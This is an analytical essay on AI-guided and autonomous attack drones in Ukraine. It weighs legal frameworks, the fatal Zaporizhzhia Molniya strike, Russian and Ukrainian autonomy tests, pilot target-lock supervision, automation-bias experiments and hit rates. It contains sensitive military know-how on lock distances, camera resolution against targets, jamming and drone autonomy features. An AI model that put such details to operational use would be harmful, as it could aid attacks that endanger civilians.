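The frameworks differ most on which types of target a drone may choose. The ICRC would allow only objects that are military by nature, and no people. The UN text calls only for appropriate limits on target types, and the American directive sets no such limits.

All three call for limits on area and time. Under the American directive, a weapon that can't stay within them must break off the attack or get further input from its operator. A drone without a link to its operator can only break off, so its software has to detect when it has left the area or run out of time.

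The three limits together determine how many civilian objects the drone might attack. Suppose it searches A square kilometres for t minutes. If the area starts with D civilian objects per square kilometre that fit the drone's target list, and r more arrive each minute, the drone could come across about D × A + r × t of them. With "truck" on the list, five civilian trucks per square kilometre, an area of two square kilometres and a new truck every ten minutes, a half-hour search puts about 13 civilian trucks at risk. Halving the area lowers that number by at least five. Replacing "truck" with "tank" lowers it to nearly zero, as long as the software doesn't mistake trucks for tanks.

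A narrow target type can therefore make up for a large area, but an area must be very small to make up for a broad type, because it grows with the square of the radius. A drone that may attack anything on its list within 100 metres of a point can choose targets across about three hectares. With a radius of one kilometre, the area is a hundred times as large.

An area limit also depends on navigation. The drones in this section mostly fly without satellite navigation and find their way by comparing the camera's view with stored pictures of the terrain. If the software mistakes one district for another, the drone will search the wrong place without registering an error. Battery life limits the duration of every flight, but no one chose that limit after considering who might be in the area.

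### The strike of 6 July 2026

The best documented attack of this kind involved a Molniya, a cheap Russian attack drone that looks like a model aeroplane. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, civilian engineers and volunteers first built it in garages from foam and plywood, and it initially cost about $300. The ordinary Molniya has target lock, but its simple tracker doesn't classify what it follows.

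In the summer of 2026, a different version of the Molniya, without a control antenna, attacked a Ukrainian facility, according to Serhii Beskrestnov, the radio specialist who now advises Ukraine's defence minister. It carried only a camera and a computer. On 3 July, Beskrestnov wrote that the Russians had begun using this version in large numbers in Zaporizhzhia (Levytska, 2026, *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia*). He warned people that a drone detector would no longer save them, since detectors pick up radio signals.

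Three days later, one of these drones came down beside a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), in The New York Times, gives the fullest account of the attack, based on Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the team that examined the wreckage. Russian operators had programmed the drone to fly to that station. Once close, it was to choose its exact target itself from the types of object its makers had trained it to recognise. The experts think it was most likely heading for the propane tanks.

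The drone did not reach them because it failed to get round a building near the petrol station, hit a wall and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old university student who was running away, and two men. The Insider, an independent Russian news site, names the men as Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told The New York Times that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

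### What came from which drone

Several reports conflate what investigators found in the drone that killed three people with what they found in other drones. Meduza points out that the wreckage of the fatal drone doesn't appear in the New York Times article. The reporters saw two other Molniyas, which had failed to explode.

| Evidence | The drone that killed three people | Other Russian drones |
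|---|---|---|
| Radio | It flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted any signal | Wreckage from before 6 July had a camera and a computer but no antenna |
| Computer | Ukrainian officials report an Nvidia module, with no published photograph | Reporters photographed Nvidia modules inside two unexploded Molniyas |
| Software | Officials say they read terrain images and target types from its module | Unclear: The Insider doesn't tie the readable data to the fatal drone |
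| Confirmation from outside Ukraine | None | Nvidia identified the modules from the photographs |

The silence of the whole group makes it unlikely that a pilot was steering by radio, but it doesn't establish that the drone chose a target, because a drone that flies to preset coordinates is also silent. The Nvidia module is also inconclusive, because it could simply match the ground below to stored pictures to keep a drone on course. Bondar called it the best proof that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. In August, Ukrainian military intelligence reported the same model of computer in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M, according to The Insider.

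A list of target types separates a drone that picks an object from one that flies to a point. Ukrainian officials say they could read the list because the module was unencrypted. No outsider has published a check of that code, so the most important evidence also depends most on the officials' word. Their account is still the best explanation available. It fits the missing antennas, the silence and the two intact drones. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, gave a similar description of the weapon, calling it a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects.

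Nvidia confirmed that the photographs showed a Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars. It told The New York Times that the computer is a consumer product with many beneficial uses, and that buyers include students and startups. The company doesn't sell the computer in Russia but acknowledged that resellers offer it widely, and said it can't track individual units after they are sold.

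Evidence of this kind may become harder to collect. By 9 July, Ukrainian crews had shot down one of the autonomous Molniyas, the first confirmed interception. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) reported that the drone had a separate circuit to blow it up if someone opened the top cover.

It is also unclear how many of these drones Russia has. Beskrestnov wrote of mass deployment, while The New York Times called the system experimental. Euromaidan Press put the total number of Molniyas launched towards Zaporizhzhia at up to ten a day.

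### Whether choosing the petrol station was enough

Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, said after the strike that machines were now making decisions to strike. It could equally be argued that people made the decision that mattered when they chose one petrol station and the moment to launch, leaving the software to work out which part of the station to hit. An anti-ship missile would not usually be said to select its own target because it steers for the engine room. On this view, the petrol station was the target and the tanks were only the aim point, so the UN text's exemption would apply because people had determined the timing and the specific target.

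That argument depends on how close the drone had to be before its software could attack a tank, and no one has published that distance. If the software could attack only on the forecourt, whoever chose the petrol station had more or less chosen the tank as well. If it began searching a kilometre away, a propane tank in somebody's yard would also have matched the list, and the software would have been selecting among all the tanks in that part of the city.

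The choice of target type is easier to assess, and it fails the ICRC's test. Propane tanks at a petrol station are civilian objects. They could become lawful targets if, for example, the station was fuelling army vehicles, but a camera can't show who the customers are. A person had to make that judgement before launch, and there is no public evidence that anyone did. Local air defence officials say that Russia has also sent these drones against pumps and tanks at other petrol stations, and against military recruitment centres, which are easier to justify as targets. The officials don't know why the Russians chose petrol stations for the tests.

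The area, by contrast, may have been quite small, but this protected nobody, since a petrol station in a city has customers, staff and passers-by, and the drone hit a building next to it. A check before launch wouldn't have helped much either, because the standard Molniya can fly up to 40 kilometres and the people at a petrol station change every few minutes.

The deaths resulted from the drone's failure at steering rather than the software's choice of target. A drone flying to fixed coordinates could have hit the same wall. A pilot watching the video might have avoided the building, or seen Bubynets running and turned away. But a pilot might also have carried on. A target chosen by a person can still be unlawful, and Russian airstrikes without any such software have killed thousands of Ukrainian civilians.

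Kramer also reports that some experts argue armies should one day be required to put AI in their weapons, because a weapon that can examine its target before striking is safer than a shell that cannot. This could be right for a drone that checks for reasons to call off its attack, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that the software in Zaporizhzhia checked for people near the tanks.

So choosing the petrol station was enough to make the people who sent the drone answerable for attacking it, but it did not give them enough control under Sharkey's conditions or those of Bode and Watts, which require someone to know the scene when the attack happens. The American directive is more lenient, since a commander's judgement at launch can be enough, but it would still have required the drone to break off once it couldn't complete the attack as planned.

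### The V2U

Russia had probably used drones that pick their own targets well before this. Beskrestnov said the system on the new Molniyas looked very similar to the one on the V2U, another Russian drone. The V2U carries a warhead of up to three kilograms and has a range of 40 to 60 kilometres, or more than 100 with a petrol engine. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" used it in combat as a fully autonomous weapon.

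The main evidence that V2U drones choose their own targets comes from wreckage examined by Ukrainian specialists. V2Us from June and July 2025 had modems for the mobile phone network, so an operator could have communicated with them. In those from October and November 2025, the specialists found no modem or other means of communication, but they did find a Jetson Orin computer and a neural network trained to recognise objects. A drone with no communication link can't receive an operator's approval, so if it attacks anything other than a fixed point, its software must have picked the target.

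CSIS also describes an incident in May 2025 in which seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled above it and then attacked together. If the software did this by itself, the limit on area had failed completely, because the drones searched for targets beyond the place people had chosen. But the incident came before the interceptions in June and July, when V2Us still carried modems. An operator could therefore have seen the crowd and redirected the group. The later drones are much better evidence of autonomy than this attack.

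The limit on type is just as uncertain. CSIS says that the V2U recognises vehicles, infrastructure and human activity, but also that it does so from contrast, shape and motion, without sorting objects by meaning, which is hard to reconcile with the first claim. If the software sorts what it sees into types, someone could restrict it to armoured vehicles. If it only reacts to things that stand out and move, it has hardly any limit on type and could attack a bus as readily as a tank. If human activity is among its permitted targets, the ICRC would want it banned outright.

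V2Us fly in groups of six or seven and may keep track of one another by the markings on their wings, though CSIS notes that this is an inference from photographs. The ICRC's proposal and the UN text also limit the scale of an attack. Group flight affects that scale because one mistake about a vehicle can lead to seven explosions when seven drones follow the same cue.

The CSIS report refers to civilian casualties from the V2U, while Bondar called Zaporizhzhia the first documented case of civilian deaths. Both could be correct, because casualties include the wounded and it is hard to document what a drone without a link was doing when it struck.

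### Shaheds with AI

There is less evidence about the Shahed, the Iranian-designed drone that Russia launches at cities and power stations hundreds of kilometres away, normally at coordinates that its crew enters beforehand. NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026) summarises a 7 July interview in which Beskrestnov said he was sure that the full automation of Shaheds with AI was only a matter of time. This forecast implies that he didn't regard the Shaheds then in use as fully automated.

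Reports of an "AI Shahed" can mean at least three things. The software may help the drone navigate without satellites, steer it onto a building that a person chose, or search for anything of a certain type. Only the third removes the human choice of target, and Beskrestnov's forecast is not evidence that a Shahed has done this.

If Russia did give Shaheds a list of target types, the time limit would be the hardest to satisfy. A long-range drone may reach its search area hours after launch, when what was known at launch about the traffic there is of little use. The limits would have to rely almost entirely on target type and on the targets being stationary.

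Beskrestnov also said in the interview that Ukraine was shooting down 30,000 Molniyas a month. That is hard to reconcile with CSIS's figure of roughly 2,200 Molniya-2 launches in September 2025, unless numbers have risen enormously or he was also counting other drones. But his basic worry doesn't depend on that number. Russia already makes Molniyas and Shaheds in bulk, so it could field this kind of software widely without a new aircraft.

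### The Chasiv Yar claim

Ukraine may have been the first to use drones that choose a target by type. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, told the magazine New Scientist that Ukrainian forces tested fully autonomous drones on Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut, in about mid-2024. The claim became public on 10 June 2026. Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* (Brizard, 2026) notes that Kokhanovskyy's statements remain the only evidence for it.

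According to Kokhanovskyy, ten quadcopters flew towards Russian positions, cut their communications link in what he called "Terminator mode", and used onboard AI to find and attack targets. Nobody could watch the video, so people learned the result only by flying other drones over the area afterwards. These showed that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck.

The claim is plausible, since software that could do this existed by 2024 and the later tests in Crimea were similar. But Kokhanovskyy works in an industry that gains from such stories, and the inspection he describes couldn't have shown whether each drone hit the target its software had picked. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) says that, if confirmed, this would be the first publicly reported use of fully autonomous weapons against people. This overlooks a UN panel's 2021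 suggestion that the Turkish Kargu-2 had done the same in Libya.

If Kokhanovskyy's account is accurate, these drones had the loosest limit on target type of any in this section. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. The only controls were the area, presumably a stretch of front where the planners believed there were only Russian soldiers, and the short time a quadcopter can stay in the air. Under the SIPRI and ICRC scheme, an area without civilians can do much to compensate for a loose limit on type. But it doesn't protect wounded or surrendering soldiers, and the test would have broken the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people even if no civilians were nearby.

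Judged by the first question, who fixes the target, the Ukrainian attack involved less human control than the Russian one in Zaporizhzhia, but it was probably less dangerous to civilians. The Russian drone had a specific destination and probably a narrow list of possible targets, but it was flying over a city. Although the Ukrainian drones had almost no restriction on what they could hit, their area may have contained only combatants.

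### Ukraine's rules and its tests

Officially, Ukraine has no weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, and it has supported UN resolutions that emphasise the human role in the use of force. According to Brizard, the defence ministry's rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify the target in the final stage of an interception. Brizard adds that the country has no official policy on deploying autonomous weapons. Ukraine therefore has no published definition of what the rules prohibit.

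Small Wars Journal instead describes the rule as a ban on using AI in the final stage of interception. Read literally, that would outlaw target lock, which Ukraine's armed forces approve and buy in large numbers. Brizard's version is more likely to be right, but it also has a problem, because nobody can verify anything in the final stage once a drone with target lock loses its link. Either the pilot's check before the lock counts as verification, or Ukrainian units break the rule every day.

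Officials' statements in 2026 don't quite match the rules. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the ministry's new Defense Artificial Intelligence Center, told the Associated Press that the aim was efficiency on the battlefield and not "100% autonomy". He also said in the same interview that the future belongs to autonomous systems and that AI can automate parts of the process from finding a target to striking it (Gatopoulos and Arhirova, *Ukraine bets on battlefield AI as the race for weapons autonomy intensifies*).

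On 8 June 2026, Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, described drones that intercept Shaheds after an operator chooses the target. President Zelensky dismissed him later that summer. The operator sees the moving targets, picks one and gives the command, and the drone then flies to it and recognises it by itself. This is close to target lock. Using Shaheds as the target profile is also safe, because little else in the sky over Ukraine looks like one, and a drone that switched to a different Shahed would do no harm.

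At the end of July, after his dismissal, Fedorov told The New York Times about another kind of drone. *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* (Kramer, 2026) reports that it chooses its targets with no radio connection to a pilot, and that Ukraine had tested it in strikes in Crimea but not mass-produced it. Fedorov expected autonomous systems that attack targets to be the next stage of the war. He didn't say what the drone was allowed to attack in Crimea, or where and for how long it could search. No deaths from these tests are publicly known. Such limits matter at least as much in Crimea as on an empty stretch of front, because Crimea is occupied territory with a large civilian population.

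The Crimean strikes are hard to reconcile with a ban on fully autonomous operation. The ministry may exempt tests, or it may consider that the people who set the drone's limits have already verified its targets. Units in the field face the same ambiguity. LB.ua reports that the Khartiia Brigade's Bumblebee can attack with or without a pilot, but it is unclear from the published rules whether the brigade may use it without one.

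## Human judgement before the lock and supervision after it

Most attack drones with guidance software still have a pilot, at least until the lock. The pilot uses judgement to decide what to mark and, while the link works, can supervise the approach and call off the attack if something changes. This supervision can make up for a hasty lock. A pilot who isn't sure about a shape on the screen can lock onto it, keep watching as it grows, and turn the drone away if the shape turns out to be a tractor.

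Once jamming cuts the link, the attack depends entirely on what the pilot knew at the moment of the lock. A pilot who expects to lose the link also has a reason to lock on earlier, from farther away, when less of the scene is visible.

### What a pilot can see, and for how long

An FPV drone's camera shows very little detail at the distances where makers say target lock works. Suppose a camera has a 100-degree view and produces a picture 1,000 pixels wide, so each pixel covers about a tenth of a degree. A truck seven metres long, seen from the side, takes up about 40 pixels at 100 metres, 8 at 500 and 4 at a kilometre. A standing adult is about 10 pixels tall at 100 metres, 2 at 500 and 1 at a kilometre. Real cameras vary, but a pilot who can see a vehicle on the road at 500 metres could easily miss someone standing next to it.

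The pilot often knows more than the picture shows, because the navigator may have a better view of the target and a duty officer may already have approved it. Some relevant facts aren't visible to any camera. Trench Art's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026) opens with an image of a Hornet about to strike a Russian van. Vans look much alike whoever drives them, so a sound decision to attack one depends on knowing which road it is on and who uses that road.

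It therefore makes sense to assess what the whole team knows. But that knowledge helps only if the pilot marks the vehicle the others have in mind, and two trucks look the same at 8 pixels.

An FPV drone can't hover while its pilot thinks. Suppose the pilot recognises a truck at 800 metres and expects to lose the link at 300 metres, at the edge of a portable jammer's range. At 25 metres a second (90 kilometres an hour), the pilot has 20 seconds to compare the shape with the navigator's description, look at what is around it and lock on. If fog hides the truut until the drone is 400 metres away, the pilot has 4 seconds. The pilot can turn and make another pass, but this drains the battery and makes the enemy more likely to notice the drone.

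The steps before the final approach have become faster too. InternetUA's *ШІ змінює сучасну війну та прискорює роботу дронів* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that early in the war, it could take about 20 minutes to get from detecting an object to a possible attack. According to the report, some stages now take less than two minutes, and sometimes only seconds. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the first covers the whole process and the second covers only individual stages. A faster decision rests on fresher information, but speed becomes a problem when nobody has time to ask who else is near the target.

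Pilots also work under threat. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion article about Ukraine's experience with military AI, describes the damage done by Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit. One Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70 percent of its drone operators in a week. Losses like that would put new people at the controls, with less practice at recognising vehicles through a poor camera.

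### When the software finds the target first

A detector can find objects before the pilot does. Radio Svoboda's *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* (2026), an October account of how Ukrainian forces use AI, quotes someone praising this ability, who says "you might not even see this target", but the AI detects it from a kilometre away and guides the drone with a small square.

This is quite plausible. At a kilometre, the truck in the example above is 4 pixels long. The drone's software also works from the camera's original picture, whereas the pilot sees only what gets through the radio link.

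The value of the pilot's judgement depends on whether the pilot identifies the object before accepting the square. A pilot who flies closer until the object is recognisable has used the square only to know where to look. A pilot who accepts it from a kilometre away because the link may not last is trusting a label with no means of checking it. That isn't an informed choice, whether or not it counts as selecting a target. A record of the two attacks might still show the same human confirmation.

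A person can catch a wrong label. An interviewee in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* describes software classifying a Ukrainian soldier as Russian. People noticed the mistake and nobody died, so the interviewee regards human confirmation as a safety measure as well as an ethical principle. But those people must have had something to compare the label with, which a pilot looking at 4 pixels does not have.

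The Cipher Brief argues more broadly that an army can keep the human step in name when people can no longer exercise meaningful judgement, either because there are too many targets to review or because the fighting moves faster than they can react. Its main example is Avengers, a Ukrainian system that analyses video from drones and cameras and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. People still validate the targets, but The Cipher Brief warns that exhausted analysts may "rubber-stamp" suggestions they can't properly re-evaluate.

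At 12,000 a week, one arrives every 50 seconds, which is too many for one person to check. But 25 people working 40 hours a week could check them all if each took five minutes. Whether the check is meaningful depends on how many analysts there are and how long they spend on each one, and The Cipher Brief gives neither number.

It also states that rubber-stamping has already occurred in Gaza, but the evidence is less clear than this suggests. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) think that early reports of Israeli operators having only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the use of the targeting software reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept.

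An FPV pilot attacks one target at a time, so the argument about speed applies much better than the one about the number of targets. The Cipher Brief also recommends treating an approval rate close to 100 percent under heavy load as a warning sign, and this could work for pilots too. A drone unit could count how often its pilots decline a square, and a pilot who never does probably isn't checking.

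The Cipher Brief also argues that it is sometimes more ethical to admit that people can't keep up. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor, for instance, is designed to destroy incoming drones without a person approving each interception. The case for this is strong when a delay of a few seconds could get people on the ground killed, but a supply truck rarely poses that kind of threat.

### Experiments on automation bias

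Psychologists and political scientists have measured how readily people accept a machine's wrong suggestion. Their results matter most for drones with detectors, since a pilot whose drone has only a tracker gets no suggestions.

In 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 young, university-educated people who had done the same task in a 2022 survey across nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide, from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail, whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave advice, which could be wrong, and participants could change their answer.

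In the easier rounds, people could check the advice against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 percent of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, and the public did so in 9.0 percent. For trials with wrong advice only, Kahn and colleagues estimate 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference to the public. Military training may explain the cadets' better results, but the groups differed in other ways, and the surveys were three years apart.

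Distrust can also be harmful. Both groups failed to switch to correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, which Kahn and colleagues call algorithm aversion. They acknowledge that some of these people may have been confident in their first answer. Judging by the number of trials, the figure also seems to include people whose first answer was already right, so it probably overstates the aversion.

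Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found far more deference. They ran two simulated drone-strike experiments with 135 and 423 people. Participants saw eight greyscale images for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with an enemy or civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had. A robot that had warned them it could make mistakes then agreed or disagreed with them at random.

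When the robot disagreed, people changed their identification in 58.3 percent of cases in the smaller experiment and 67.3 percent in the larger one. Their accuracy in those cases fell to 53.8 and 41.3 percent, from overall starting levels of 72.1 and 65.0 percent.

The two studies' results differ partly because Holbrook and colleagues counted only cases of disagreement, but much of the gap probably comes from whether people could check the advice. The West Point cadets had both the aircraft and the guide in front of them. Holbrook's participants had only their memory of a picture they had seen for less than a second, and those who deferred to the advice had been less confident to begin with. A pilot accepting a square on the screen is more like the cadets when it surrounds a clearly visible tank, and more like Holbrook's participants when it surrounds 4 pixels.

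People seem to rely more on automated systems when they have less time. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants made their own decision, then saw an automated system's answer, and relied on it more under greater time pressure.

Time pressure also makes people overlook things, so a hurried drone pilot could miss a person beside a targeted truck. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, a 2021 experiment, accuracy fell from 90.4 percent under low time pressure to 83.7 percent under high pressure, mainly because people missed more targets. Accuracy was no better with an automated aid (86.3 percent) than without one (88.3 percent).

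None of these people were drone pilots in a war, and Holbrook and colleagues point out that their task doesn't resemble real military procedures. Pilots have some advantages over the participants. They can talk to a navigator who has another view, and they often learn from a reconnaissance drone whether they hit the target, although a hit on a truck doesn't show whose truck it was. But they are also at a disadvantage, because people in the aircraft, robot and face experiments committed to an answer before they got any advice, while a pilot whose screen already shows a square may never form an independent opinion.

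Using these percentages as error rates for pilots would therefore be a mistake. The more general finding, that people defer more when they can't check and have little time, probably applies to pilots too. Those conditions fit a pilot locking on at long range ahead of a jammer quite well.

Training is another uncertainty. Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), an experiment with 9,000 adults, found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, while those with a little knowledge trusted it too much. This excess trust levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Soldiers can learn to use target lock in a day or less, so some may know just enough to trust it too much.

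Better software won't necessarily reduce automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which reported more automation bias with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. The soldiers who found target lock unreliable in 2025 had good reason to watch it closely, but a pilot has less reason to do so when the last fifty squares all contained real trucks.

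### From lock to impact

The scene around the target keeps changing after the lock. The table shows how much it changes when the drone flies at 25 metres a second, slightly above the top speed of the Lupynis-10. The figures are for a person walking at 1.4 metres a second and a truck driving towards the target.

| Distance at lock | Time to impact | Distance a person walks | Distance a truck drives at 40 km/h |
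|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 4 s | 5.6 m | 44 m |
| 500 m | 20 s | 28 m | 222 m |
| 1,000 m | 40 s | 56 m | 444 m |

When a pilot locks on from farther away, they know less about what is around the target, and more can change before impact. At 100 metres, anyone on foot who will be next to the target at impact is already close to it, and the pilot has a fair chance of seeing them. At a kilometre, the pilot probably can't make out a person, and someone can leave a house 50 metres from the target and reach it before the drone does.

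The link doesn't usually fail at the moment of the lock. If the pilot locks on at 500 metres and loses the link at 200, the pilot can supervise for 12 seconds and nobody can for the last 8, which is long enough for a person to walk about 11 metres. An assessor who knows only the lock distance will therefore tend to overestimate how long the drone was unsupervised.

Even with a perfect link, if the video runs two seconds late, as CSIS's interviewees reported, and the pilot takes a second to react, the pilot cannot respond to anything that happens in the last three seconds before impact, when the drone covers the final 75 metres. If the drone locks on at 100 metres, the pilot can respond only to what happens in the first second after the lock. A pilot can therefore supervise very little of a short locked approach, with or without jamming, although a short approach also needs less supervision.

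The pilot also has to notice that something is wrong. Kahn and colleagues distinguish between following a machine's bad advice and failing to act because the machine gave no warning. Supervising a lock can easily lead to the second error, but their experiment tested only the first. If the lock drifts from a truck to the wall behind it, the screen may still show a steady square and no alarm.

### Abort functions

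Most of the loitering munitions that Bode and Watts studied reportedly let the operator call off an attack. Elbit Systems, the Israeli maker of the SkyStriker, claims that the operator can abort until two seconds before impact. At 25 metres a second, the weapon would then be 50 metres from its target. In the 500-metre example, the operator could intervene during the first 18 of the 20 seconds, and a person could walk less than three metres in the last two.

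The SkyStriker's claimed ability to accept an abort command until two seconds before impact allows very good supervision on paper, but the operator also needs time to see a reason to abort. With the same two-second delay and one-second reaction, the operator could respond only to events at least five seconds before impact. The SkyStriker may well have a faster link than a cheap FPV drone, but it still needs one. An operator who lost the picture ten seconds before impact couldn't use the remaining eight seconds in which the weapon would have accepted an abort command.

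The pilot of an FPV drone can abort an attack by taking back the controls, but not after the link is lost. Deactivating a weapon when its link breaks, as Bode and Watts suggest, would defeat the purpose of target lock.

A time limit on flight without contact is a possible compromise. A drone that breaks off its attack after eight seconds without contact could still complete the last 200 metres at 25 metres a second. A crew that locked on from a kilometre away would have to keep the link for the first 800 metres. The drone would need somewhere safe to come down after breaking off, which is hard to guarantee, but the limit would at least set how long it may fly unsupervised.

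A test with a good link can make supervision look more dependable than it would be in combat. In January 2026, a BAE Systems drone with software from Scaleout flew over a snow-covered Swedish range, detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and attacked it. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей* (2026), which relays an article in TechRadar, reports that a pilot stood by with an unbroken connection and never had to step in. Having a pilot on standby is sensible in a test, but the main attraction of a drone that chooses its own target is that it works without a link, and the pilot could not intervene without one.

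### Pilots on a cable

Fibre-optic drones avoid most of these problems because the pilot stays connected until impact. In the 500-metre example, the pilot can watch somebody walk 28 metres towards the truck and has until roughly the last second to steer the drone into a field. The pilot may still not know whose truck it is, and can make a bad or unlawful decision even with a clear view. But the pilot can correct a mistaken first impression, which is impossible after link loss.

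A connected pilot also handles surprises better. Samuel Bendett, an analyst of Russian military technology, writes in International Policy Digest that early forms of AI-enabled autonomy adapt poorly to fast-changing conditions. He adds that most systems still rely on human operators despite heavy jamming.

Under the UN text's words "as far as feasible", a government can less easily blame jamming if most of the drones it uses have a cable, as they do in Ukraine's National Guard.

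The argument doesn't apply to every strike. A cable drone couldn't have reached the supplies that the Vyriy 15 reportedly hit 110 kilometres away. But if a crew had a cable drone available, it would be fair to ask why it used radio and target lock against a truck near a village eight kilometres away.

### Why an artillery shell is a useful comparison

The simplest argument against target lock is that a crew loses control when it loses the link, because it can no longer make the timely intervention that Roff and Moyes require. The ability to intervene matters because Additional Protocol I requires an attacker to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military, and a crew with no picture is much less likely to find that out.

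The main reply is that nobody can recall an artillery shell either. A shell fired at a target 20 kilometres away takes roughly a minute to arrive, longer than any of the flights in the table, and a person can walk 84 metres in that time. The shell may also land well wide of the target, and it usually carries more explosive than a small drone. If control required the ability to intervene until impact, artillery would never have been under human control, and few armies or lawyers would accept that conclusion. On this view, a person controls the weapon by deciding to fire it, provided they know enough about what will follow.

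The reply holds for a truck parked in an open field. Suppose a reconnaissance crew has just looked over the field, the pilot locks on from 300 metres, and then the link fails. The pilot knows where the drone will strike and who is nearby, and the drone arrives in 12 seconds. It would be odd to say that a shell fired at the same truck is under human control but this drone is not. The lack of supervision is still a drawback, but good judgement before the lock makes up for most of it.

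The comparison does not hold when the truck is moving. Gunners choose a point on the ground, and the shell lands near it even if the truck turns off the road, so they can assess in advance who might be there. A locked drone follows the truck. If the truck is 500 metres ahead and driving directly away at 40 kilometres an hour, a drone flying at 25 metres a second needs about 36 seconds to catch it, and the truck travels 400 metres in that time. A truck that was in open country when the pilot locked on can be among houses when the drone hits it.

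The pilot can partly deal with this by looking ahead. In the chase just described, the truck travels about 80 metres before the drone reaches it for every 100 metres between them at the lock, so a pilot who locks on from 100 metres needs to know what is on the next 80 metres of road. If there are no houses or people along it, the decision is nearly as well informed as a gunner's. From a kilometre, the pilot would need to know 800 metres of road, including every turning the driver might take. Few pilots with a wide-angle camera and a failing link would know that much.

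Looking ahead doesn't help if the lock moves to another vehicle. Shells also miss, but they scatter around the aiming point in a pattern that armies have measured, so gunners can allow for it. When a lock moves, the drone flies toward a different object, perhaps the bus behind the truck. The pilot can't allow for that without knowing how often it happens with that module, in that light and on that kind of road.

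## Predictability, testing and changing software

A weapon is predictable if its users can tell before an attack what it is likely to do, including how it is likely to fail. For a drone with terminal guidance, this includes knowing how often its lock jumps to another vehicle, and in what conditions. Accuracy, by contrast, is how often, or how closely, the weapon hits what its users aimed at.

Artillery can be predictable without being accurate, because gunners know how widely its shells scatter. A drone that hits the marked truck 95 times out of 100 is accurate, but if nobody knows where it goes the other five times, its crew can't judge whether to use it near a bus stop.

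An average hit rate can also mislead the crew. Suppose a module hits its target in 95 percent of attacks on open roads and 30 percent of attacks among trees. If half the attacks are of each kind, the overall rate is 62.5 percent, which is far too low for roads and far too high for trees. The crew needs the separate figures to judge when to trust the lock.

Military planners also call a weapon predictable when its results vary little from one campaign to the next. *Modeling the Lethality of Small Attack Drones and Loitering Munitions* (2026) simulated 1,000 attacks on well-defended armoured vehicles. FPV drones disabled about 140 vehicles in a bad campaign and 244 in a good one, while expensive loitering munitions disabled 430 to 507. The loitering munitions' results vary less partly because the model assumes that FPV drones have a more variable success rate. These figures help a commander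 decide how many drones to order, but they don't include what the failed drones hit.

### Published hit rates

CSIS based its estimate of the gain from terminal guidance on interviews. People from several military organisations and companies agreed on the figure, so it isn't one company's sales claim, but CSIS reports no count of flights. A similar figure circulated before the software was common. According to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*, an unnamed official gave Reuters an estimate for manual flying in 2024 and a forecast for guided drones.

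Two sources give figures for particular products. Velhan, in *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*, relays Le Monde's report on one unit's first trial of The Fourth Law's TFL-1 module and another unit's first combat strikes with it. DroneXL (2026) gives a rate for the Bumblebee drone from a sales pamphlet that The New York Times obtained.

| Source | Basis | Without guidance | With guidance |
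|---|---|---|---|
| GZERO Media | One official's estimate and forecast | 30–50% | About 80% (forecast) |
| CSIS | Interviews | 10–20%; 30–50% for highly skilled pilots | 70–80% |
| Jajcay | Count of one team's sorties | 43% | No figure |
| *Modeling the Lethality* | Fragmentary Ukrainian reports on FPV drones | 20–50%, not separated by guidance | No separate figure |
| Velhan | Trial, then combat | No figure | 10 of 10, then about 10 of 20 |
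| DroneXL | Sales pamphlet | No figure | Over 70% |

The success rate with the software is roughly double CSIS's figure for highly skilled pilots and about five times its figure for ordinary missions.

The hit rate depends just as much on what is counted. Jajcay's 43 percent excludes sorties in which the drone hit the target but the warhead failed. These made up about another 10 percent, so roughly 53 percent of sorties struck the pilot's intended target. If the count includes missions that the team declined because of weather, faults or jamming, the success rate falls to between 20 and 30 percent.

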